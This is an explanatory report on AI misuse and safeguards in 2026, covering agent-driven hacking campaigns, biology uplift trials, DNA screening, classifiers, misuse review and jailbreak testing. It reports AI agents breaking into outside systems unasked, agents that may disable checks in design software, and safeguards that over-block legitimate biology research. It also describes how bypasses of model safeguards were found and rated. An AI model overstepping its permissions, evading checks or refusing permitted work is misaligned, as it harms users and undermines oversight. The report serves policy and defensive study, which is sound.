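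AI agents have also got into outside systems during tests without being asked to. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

### Criminal use in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the computer attacks it covers, agents carried out or coordinated the work rather than answering questions.

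The criminals included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation also collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Others stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

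A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The month-long campaign ran entirely on access stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist paid nothing for the AI. A group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations and had agents search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

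The cases in Anthropic's report show that individuals and small groups with some skill can now run campaigns that used to need a team, but they provide much less evidence about complete beginners. Two of the Chinese-speaking operators were computer engineering students, and one of them had interned at a security company. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, and it can see only what people do with Claude. Its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers therefore goes a little too far, as does CyberScoop's summary that the report shows AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill.

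A larger sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems rather than for their hacking skill. This fits the distinction between AI that gives advice and AI that does work, since an attacker who coordinates agents is using them to do work.

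Despite such cases, no rise in attacks was visible for most of the year. At the start of November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were still warning of a rise that experts had not yet observed. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software made for authorised security tests with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

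The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave them no new abilities. Compared with other available tools, then, the agents' advantage is mostly in speed, scale, persistence and cost. A rise in AI-assisted attacks also may not mean an equal rise in total attacks, because some hackers who would have attacked anyway have probably switched to agents.

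Of the four factors in expected harm, the number of attempts has the strongest evidence of an increase. AISI's tests suggest that the chance of success is rising too, although attackers mostly use weaker models than the ones that solved Zero Energy. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The evidence that agents create new attackers is weak. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

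### How defenders use the same skills

An agent that can find flaws in a program can help the program's owner repair them. It can also work out which flaws to fix first, and write and test the repairs. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, traces agents' progress at this work. In 2024 an agent found and repaired one flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, during a competition. A year later, Google announced that its agent had found about 20 previously unknown flaws in popular free software.

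By October 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, were fixing more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to the NCSC's chief executive in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Defenders may not need the best model to find flaws. AISI tried several models on its own systems, and every one found something worth fixing.

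Developers also give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offer selected security teams stronger hacking abilities so they can find flaws before attackers have equally good agents. Anthropic similarly shared its lattice-cryptography drafts with defenders before publication. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, defenders have roughly that long to use their head start.

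But a repair protects nobody until someone installs it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw, a firm that installs every repair after 35 days is exposed for five days. If agents cut the attackers' time to two days, the firm is exposed for 33 days. To get back to five, it would have to install repairs within a week. The NCSC now wants technical staff to install repairs within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

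Many organisations cannot do that. A hospital has to test a repair before it restarts machines that patients depend on, and the makers of old equipment may no longer issue repairs. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses open across Britain. Meserole worries most about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled hackers used to ignore many of them because they were not worth the effort, but that protection disappears when an attempt costs a few dollars. Each flaw that agents find in a widely used program also gives thousands of organisations another repair to install.

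### The balance between attack and defence

The balance between attack and defence describes which side gains more when both get better tools. An improvement in agents that reaches everyone moves the balance towards attackers if expected harm rises, and towards defenders if it falls. In the example of the small firms, agents raised the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage by a combined factor of nine. Defenders would have to cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from one in 50 to one in 450 to keep expected harm unchanged.

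David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that attackers can for now use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses only a little time, but a defender's agent could close a hospital ward by making the same mistake, so a careful organisation makes its agents wait for approval. Attackers also need to find only one way in. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time, partly because safeguards on closed models do not stop a skilled person from using an open-weight one.

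Defenders have some advantages even now. They get the strongest models first, can inspect their own code at leisure, and can watch their networks, which nobody did on Zero Energy. The record number of repairs also came months before the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks. These advantages help a large software company far more than a small water supplier, so both sides could be right about the short run, but for different organisations.

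Defenders may gain the advantage in the long run because each flaw needs repairing only once. After the repair reaches every copy of a program, attackers have to find another flaw. Developers can also have agents search new software for flaws before releasing it, and rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of mistake. If the supply of flaws in important software is limited, defenders should eventually find most of them.

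New code keeps adding to that supply, however. If programmers create $w$ flaws a year and each survives for an average of $T$ years, the number open at any time is

$$F = wT$$

A company that creates 100 software flaws a year and takes two years to remove each has 200 open at once. If its programmers began to add eight times as much code, as Anthropic's have, with the same number of flaws per line, the company would have to find and repair each flaw within three months to stay at 200. Better agents may well write safer code, which would make this easier, but agents are also new targets. Rescorla points out that nobody knows how to secure them completely against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attackers can also still fool employees, which no software repair prevents.

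Attackers will most likely gain an advantage over the next few years, mainly against organisations that are slow to install security updates, while well-maintained software becomes harder to break into than it is today. How long that advantage lasts depends more on how quickly hospitals, councils and small firms replace old equipment and install updates than on the next AI model. Governments could track this by comparing how long organisations take to install an update with how soon attackers first exploit the flaw it fixes.

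## Biological and other physical attacks

An attack on a computer network can succeed without anyone leaving a desk. A physical attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and the lack of any one of them can stop a person who already knows what to do. In the broadest terms, the attacker has to plan the attack, acquire what it needs, make the weapon and release it. If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole attack works is

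$$p = p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{acquire}} \times p_{\text{make}} \times p_{\text{release}}$$

Suppose the four chances are 50%, 20%, 5% and 20%, so the attack works one time in a thousand. Perfect planning advice would only double the overall chance of success, because the plan is already good half the time. Raising the chance of making the weapon from 5% to 25% would multiply the overall chance by five. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether AI helps people in the laboratory as well as on paper.

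*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model, which listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. Such a list covers part of the planning for a chemical attack. Someone would still have to get the ingredients, make one of the molecules and turn it into a weapon.

### Early studies and question tests

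Concern that chatbots could help people carry out biological attacks goes back to a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within an hour, chatbots had named possible pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. Later studies added a comparison group and found less cause for concern. RAND, a research organisation, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, which could have been due to chance. Both results are now out of date because the models tested were far weaker than today's.

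By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The leading model got 43.8% right, while virologists got 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts (METR, 2026).

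Experts wrote those questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, so trials with beginners are more informative. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts wrote laboratory procedures for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one person in ten could write one with the internet alone, about one in three could with AI.

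*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gain across ten computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, above the virologists' average. According to Scale AI, which took part in the research, the models' refusals did little to stop novices from getting information.

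### Novices in real laboratories

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The research group Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions.

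Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring out small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the middle three simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. In the last two weeks, the group could also use GPT-5.

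In a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees had three days to insert a gene into a common laboratory bacterium and get it to make a protein. Half of them could use OpenAI's o1 (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). An earlier version of ChatGPT had repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one, but o1 did not seem to make this mistake.

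| Test | With AI | Internet only | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds with AI 2.6 to 6.9 times as high |
| Active Site, all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Success rate with AI 0.24 to 2.62 times as high |
| Active Site, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Chance alone would favour AI this much 6% of the time |
| Los Alamos, whole task at first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Chance alone would favour AI this much 26% of the time |

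The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% is weak evidence because so few people finished. Active Site's researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and at the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little, and a threefold gain on a typical task looks unlikely.

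Between the second week and the last, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment.

### What held the novices back

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked the obvious explanation, that practical skill can't be learned from a chat window, against the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to work out at a computer which pieces to use and how to join them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that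 could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41%.

Much of the failure therefore happened at a step done on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the physical work. But a null result from mid-2025 is clearly a poor guide to models released since.

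Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They consider only that kind of expert judgment a serious barrier. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the reanalysis and the virology test.

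The Active Site trial supports them on single skills, since more than half of the unaided novices learned to grow cells. It supports them less on whole projects, since only 9 of 153 people completed all three core tasks, even with a free, stocked laboratory. Skills that people can learn separately can still be hard to combine. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined group could take a year.

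Models have not fully replaced expert judgment either. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it. Novices, unlike experienced biologists, usually can't give such hints.

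For that reason, trained biologists who lack one speciality may be a greater worry than complete beginners. They already have the practical skill, and AI could supply much of what they lack. Neither laboratory trial included them. Repeating the Active Site trial with late-2026 models and a group of biology graduates would be much more useful than another set of exam questions.

Even a large effect in such a trial would not raise the danger by the same factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller rise in risk makes sense if materials, motive and the other stages still hold most would-be attackers back.

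### Agents, biological software and laboratories for hire

Both laboratory trials tested models that gave advice, but agents can also do some of the work, such as running specialised software that predicts how proteins and genes behave or designs new ones. Outsiders find this software hard to use because they have to choose the right program, prepare the data, type commands and interpret technical results. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief, warns that agents could take over these steps, which would let less skilled people use existing tools and let experts attempt designs that are now impractical. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also expects agents to help experts generate and test far more designs.

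Design software has produced complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these genomes worked in the laboratory. But Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares found no published case of researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. A new genetic sequence is also not necessarily dangerous, since a pathogen has to copy itself, spread and survive the immune system.

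Robots are beginning to do the manual work as well. BioMARS, a system that combines AI agents with a two-armed robot, has grown cells about as well as people do, which is one of the skills the Active Site novices spent weeks learning. In Shanghai, researchers built AutoDNA, a laboratory where agents turn a request in plain language into an experiment. Its demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, without cells or animals. As Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals, restock supplies and deal with some equipment failures. The user of an automated laboratory therefore needs much less skill, but only because other people have supplied that skill.

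Customers of a "cloud laboratory" send instructions over the internet, and the laboratory's machines and staff carry them out. The Forum expects agents to make such services usable with less expertise, so a lack of hands-on skill would be less of a barrier to misuse. But the laboratory can ask who the customer is and what the work is for, keep records, and refuse the work. Whether these services make misuse easier overall therefore depends on how carefully they check. Checks inside the design software look less dependable, because experiments cited by the Forum suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

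### Robots and drones

A general AI model can direct a drone or other robot much as it directs a kitchen robot, by sending instructions to a system that controls the movements. This helps an attacker little if they could steer the machine by remote control anyway. It would help more if one person could use agents to run many machines at once, because the number of attacks would then depend much less on the number of attackers.

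Hardware limits attacks with robots more than it limits computer attacks. An attacker can copy an agent for almost nothing but has to obtain each extra machine, which costs money and may leave evidence. Robots that handle objects still do badly in changed surroundings, as the RoboDojo tests showed, and an attacker can't arrange the surroundings as a factory can. Flying across open space is much easier than handling objects, so drones are likely to become a concern sooner.

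### A virus spreads by itself, but a vaccine does not

A software repair can travel as fast as a computer attack, but a vaccine has to catch up with a disease that is already spreading. Suppose that 1,000 people have a new disease when doctors notice it, and that the number doubles every week. After $w$ weeks the number is

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{w}$$

If a vaccine takes two weeks to design and ten weeks to test and produce, about 4 million people will have had the disease before the first dose is ready. An agent that designed the vaccine in an hour would cut that to about 1 million. Halving the time for testing and production instead would cut it to about 130,000. At a million doses a day, vaccinating a country of 60 million people would then take two months, long enough for the number of cases to double eight more times if nothing else slows the disease.

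Real outbreaks slow down sooner, because people avoid one another and those who recover often become immune. AI-designed vaccines would still help, since in the example each week saved halves the number of people infected by the time vaccination starts. But most of the delay comes from steps that agents can't do alone. Governments can shorten it by building vaccine factories in advance. They can also store masks and improve ventilation, which work against many airborne diseases before anyone has identified the pathogen. This asymmetry doesn't apply to poisons such as sarin, which don't spread by copying themselves.

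### Screening DNA orders

Since defence is slow after a release, it makes sense to stop an attack before anyone makes the weapon. One good time to do this is when someone orders DNA. Biologists routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. This step turns a design on a computer into a physical object, so a check there can work whichever AI model the customer used.

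The company compares each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. If a sequence matches, a specialist can ask what the order is for or refuse it. A university laboratory that makes vaccines may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so checking the customer's identity matters as much as checking the sequence.

AI design software can produce a sequence that does the same job as a known one without looking much like it, so a screening program that searches for similar sequences may miss it. The Forum reports that upgraded screening tools can detect some of these redesigned sequences, as well as some that customers have split into pieces. The tools will need regular updates, much like antivirus software.

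American policy on screening has been unsettled since 2025. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework published in April 2024 then made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. Funded laboratories had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that met the framework's requirements, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the part of the health department that prepares for emergencies.

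In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not confirm that they had, according to Legis1 (2026), and in September ASPR's website still described the new version as pending. The old framework covered only federally funded work, which left a large gap because privately funded buyers could use suppliers that do not screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, partly fills this gap with a common screening standard, but membership is voluntary.

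Even if nine out of ten companies voluntarily screened their orders, someone trying to avoid screening could use the tenth. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would close this gap within the United States by having the Commerce Department require companies to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

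The letter also asks for compulsory records, which would help detect dangerous purchases split across several companies. Each company sees only what a customer buys from it, so screening single orders can't catch orders that look harmless separately but could add up to something dangerous. Benchtop machines are harder to cover because the buyer can make DNA without ordering each sequence. For those, the check has to be built into the machine or be part of the decision to sell it.

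## Safeguards in the model and in the service that runs it

DNA screening can stop a weapon after someone has designed it, but AI developers can step in earlier, while that person is still asking a model for help. Suppose a researcher at a vaccine company asks Claude Fable 5.2 why the weakened virus she is growing keeps dying. She has to grow it to make the vaccine, but someone who meant harm could ask almost the same question. Several layers of safeguards apply to her question, and each uses different information.

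### What the model knows and what it refuses

A developer can delete dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) says this is difficult because the same facts about viruses help people make vaccines and weapons, and because a model may work out the missing facts from the harmless text that remains. UK AISI reports early evidence that deleting harmful sources can remove dangerous abilities while keeping useful ones, though it is unclear how precise the method can be. Removing a model's ability to recognise security flaws would also stop it from repairing them, and the Frontier Model Forum describes attempts to remove hacking abilities as largely experimental.

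So the model probably knows enough to answer the researcher, and refusal training affects whether it does. Developers show the model examples of helpful answers and of refusals, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses judged safe by people or by another AI model applying written principles. Some also use "safe-completion" training, which teaches the model to give the harmless part of an answer instead of either answering fully or refusing.

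The model has only the conversation to go on. It can't check that the researcher works where she says she does. Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, which is why developers don't rely on it alone. (With an open-weight model, a user can cheaply train the refusals away.)

### Filters that check the question and the answer

A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller AI model that scores each exchange for signs of harm. If the score passes a cutoff, the service blocks the answer or sends the question to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, most of its applications send flagged biology questions from Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5, and flagged hacking questions to Opus 4.8. The vaccine researcher would probably get her answer from Opus 5.

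Checking every exchange thoroughly is expensive. The original version of Anthropic's filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the cost down by running a cheap filter on everything and a better one only on what the cheap one flags. In one version, the cheap filter cost about a third as much per exchange and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The pair therefore cost

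$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

times as much as running the better filter on everything. The team then replaced the cheap filter with a probe, a small calculation on signals that the main model produces anyway as it writes, which costs almost nothing. Fable 5 came out with a similar two-stage design for hacking, according to SC Media.

The filter that uses less compute can be set to flag too much, because its alarms only trigger a closer look. Mistakes by the better filter matter more because its alarms affect customers.

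### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. That sounds accurate. But 100,000 requests contain 99,999 harmless ones, of which the filter flags about 100, and only one harmful request for it to catch. In general,

$$\text{false alarms per true alarm} = \frac{f(1-b)}{cb}$$

where $b$ is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), $c$ is the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

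| Harmful requests | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 105 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1 |

Even a filter that caught every harmful request would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Nobody knows what share of requests is really harmful, but for weapons requests it is presumably very low.

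False alarms fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles misuse, so a rate that is low overall, such as 0.1%, can be high for them. If biologists send 0.5% of all requests and get 90% of the false alarms, the filter wrongly flags 18% of their requests and about one in 10,000 of everyone else's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the resemblance with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

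Developers can trade false alarms against missed harm by moving the cutoff. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", which it made unusually wide for Fable 5. At launch, the model itself answered almost no biology questions, even everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone. That is a fair defence of a temporary measure, but the safeguards still blocked professional drug research after the August update.

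A second check can reduce either false alarms or missed harmful requests, depending on how the service combines it with the first. Suppose it is as accurate as the original filter and makes unrelated mistakes. If the service blocks a request only when both checks flag it, there is one false alarm for every nine correct ones, but the share of harmful requests missed rises from 5% to about 10%. If either check can block a request, the share missed falls to 0.25%, but false alarms double. Developers use both arrangements. The two stages of a filter must both flag a request to block it, while refusal training, filters and later reviews can each stop a user separately.

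In practice, the mistakes that different checks make are correlated. A vaccine question that confuses one AI model will often confuse another, so a developer gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second copy of the same one.

### Reviewing sessions and accounts

Reviews of whole conversations can find harm that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic does part of this with a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each answer, the service prompts the model to assess the conversation so far. The assessment covers whether the user may be asking for something harmful, the kind of harm, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and adds only a few words.

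On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks answers, but here an alarm only queues a conversation for review. The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so it doesn't count misuse that both missed. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence that it works.

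People can't read everything that AI flags. With the filter in the example, a service that receives 100 million requests a day would get about 101,000 alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than a thousand full-time reviewers. Reviewers therefore need a way to find the few alarms that matter, and looking at an account's history is one of the best.

Persistent misuse is easier to catch than a single harmful request, even with a poor filter. Suppose an ordinary customer sends 200 requests a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of three or more alarms in a month is about 0.1%. For an attacker who sends 20 harmful requests, each with an 80% chance of getting past the filter, it is 79%. But the vaccine researcher, with 18% of her 200 requests flagged, would collect about 36 alarms a month and look worse than the attacker.

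When reviewers find misuse, the developer can close the account, improve its filters and report what it found. Anthropic says it did all of this in the cases in its September 2026 report, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. But some of the harm has usually happened before reviewers find the misuse. The person may come back under another name, or may have been using a stolen account, like the French-speaking activist who attacked political parties.

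Reviewing conversations also requires storing them. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for this purpose, which some businesses can't accept. It has built a version for them that checks for misuse spread over many requests and leaves the conversations in the customer's own cloud storage. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this version entered public testing in November.

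### Why agents are harder to check than chats

An agent's session can run to thousands of actions, and each one gives a filter another chance to be wrong. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per exchange, a ten-message chat has about a 1% chance of an interruption. If the service checked each of an agent's 2,000 actions separately, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

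In practice, alarms cluster in certain sessions, so the figure for a typical session is lower. Keeping the risk at 1% would still require a filter that wrongly flags only about one action in 200,000.

Harm is also harder to see in an agent's work. A break-in consists largely of steps that administrators take every day, such as listing the machines on a network or reading a settings file. When a lead agent divides the job among subagents, each one's instructions may look innocent. A check therefore has to cover the whole job, so there is more text to review, and the decision comes later, when the agent may already have acted.

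Even the complete record may not show whether the work is lawful. A hospital can hire a security firm to test its network by breaking in, and the firm's agent would do much the same things as a criminal's. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is prohibited, and repairing a known flaw is benign. The hospital's test is high-risk dual use, where legitimate and harmful work differ only in who is doing it and with what permission. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block this whole category until the company had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

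### How developers and governments test safeguards

Developers pay outsiders and invite government institutes to try to get forbidden answers out of their models. The most serious failure is a "universal" bypass, a single method that works for most harmful requests in a field. Judging the results requires knowing how much effort a bypass takes and how much the safeguards get in the way of ordinary users.

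| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic that Anthropic's weapons filters refuse or flag | 0.38% (January 2025) | 0.05% (January 2026) |
| Attempts by Anthropic's testers per serious failure found | 53,000 | 113,000 |
| Expert time UK AISI needed to defeat biology safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Biology questions that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model | Almost all (June 2026) | About 85% fewer (August 2026) |

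The 113,000 figure is based on only two failures, so it could easily be far off. It also applies to an intermediate version of the filters. In more than 1,700 hours of testing on the final version, nobody found a bypass that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

UK AISI's figures show an improvement between two leading systems released six months apart, but its later results were much more uneven than that suggests. Simple, widely known methods still got past the safeguards of some recent systems, and safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. Protection depended on how much work the company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not noticeably better protected.

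Anthropic's strongest public models have done better in testing. Anthropic reports that the US government, UK AISI, outside firms and its own staff tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its release without finding a universal bypass. For its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic had found no evidence of a bypass in its most severe category. Testers still find failures in the best-defended systems.

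Three days after Fable 5's release, the American government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. A new filter now stops that one technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in routine programming.

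Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for rating such failures. A bypass scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works for more tasks, needs less effort to use and is easier to find. A bypass that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when defenders were just learning of it. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A shared scale would have been useful in June, when there was no agreed way to judge how serious the failure was.

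Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets the model look for software flaws, but not write code to exploit them. That part of the drop came from a change in the rules, not from a more accurate filter. The change probably still helps defenders.

### Who the safeguards hold back

UK AISI expects every dangerous ability to become cheap and widely available eventually. The best argument for strong safeguards on the leading models is that they can delay this, giving software companies time to repair flaws and governments time to prepare for outbreaks. In hacking, the delay will probably last months, because open-weight models soon catch up.

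Anthropic's threat report offers some support. It includes no cases of hacking with Fable or Mythos models and only one case of other misuse, in which someone used a model's answers to train another model. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the eight months covered, and the report can't include misuse that went undetected.

However, safeguards may hinder the most dangerous people least. The 1,700 hours of testing is about one employee's working year, and a state weapons programme could assign a whole team to finding a bypass. Anthropic concedes that such a team knows enough biology to make its questions look like ordinary research. The team could also share the bypass with less skilled people. Honest researchers won't try to get round a filter, so it may delay them more than a spy.

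An attacker who bypasses a model's safeguards may end up with a noticeably worse assistant. Two bypasses that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues examined lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The size of the loss varied a lot, though, and a skilled attacker could look for a bypass that weakens the model less. An attacker with a long project also has to avoid being caught in account reviews for months, which is harder than getting one answer.

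The objection therefore seems right about skilled groups, but safeguards are still useful against novices, who gain the most from a model's help in biology and are the least able to get around them. Better filters will do less to stop experts, because a careful attacker can send the same questions as a virologist, and the developer can tell them apart only by knowing who is asking.

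## Deciding who may use which model

Unlike filters, which screen requests, access controls depend on who the user is. A virologist, for example, can prove their identity and profession with a passport, confirmation from an employer and a research record.

### What a developer can take back

A developer can keep a model to itself, offer it to vetted organisations, offer it to the public with safeguards, or publish its weights. Each choice leaves the developer with a different amount of control if something goes wrong.

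| Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | The Claude model that found the lattice attack | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 | One organisation's access, or everyone's |
| The public, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2 | An account, an ability or the whole model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | DeepSeek's R1 | Only its own download page and future versions |

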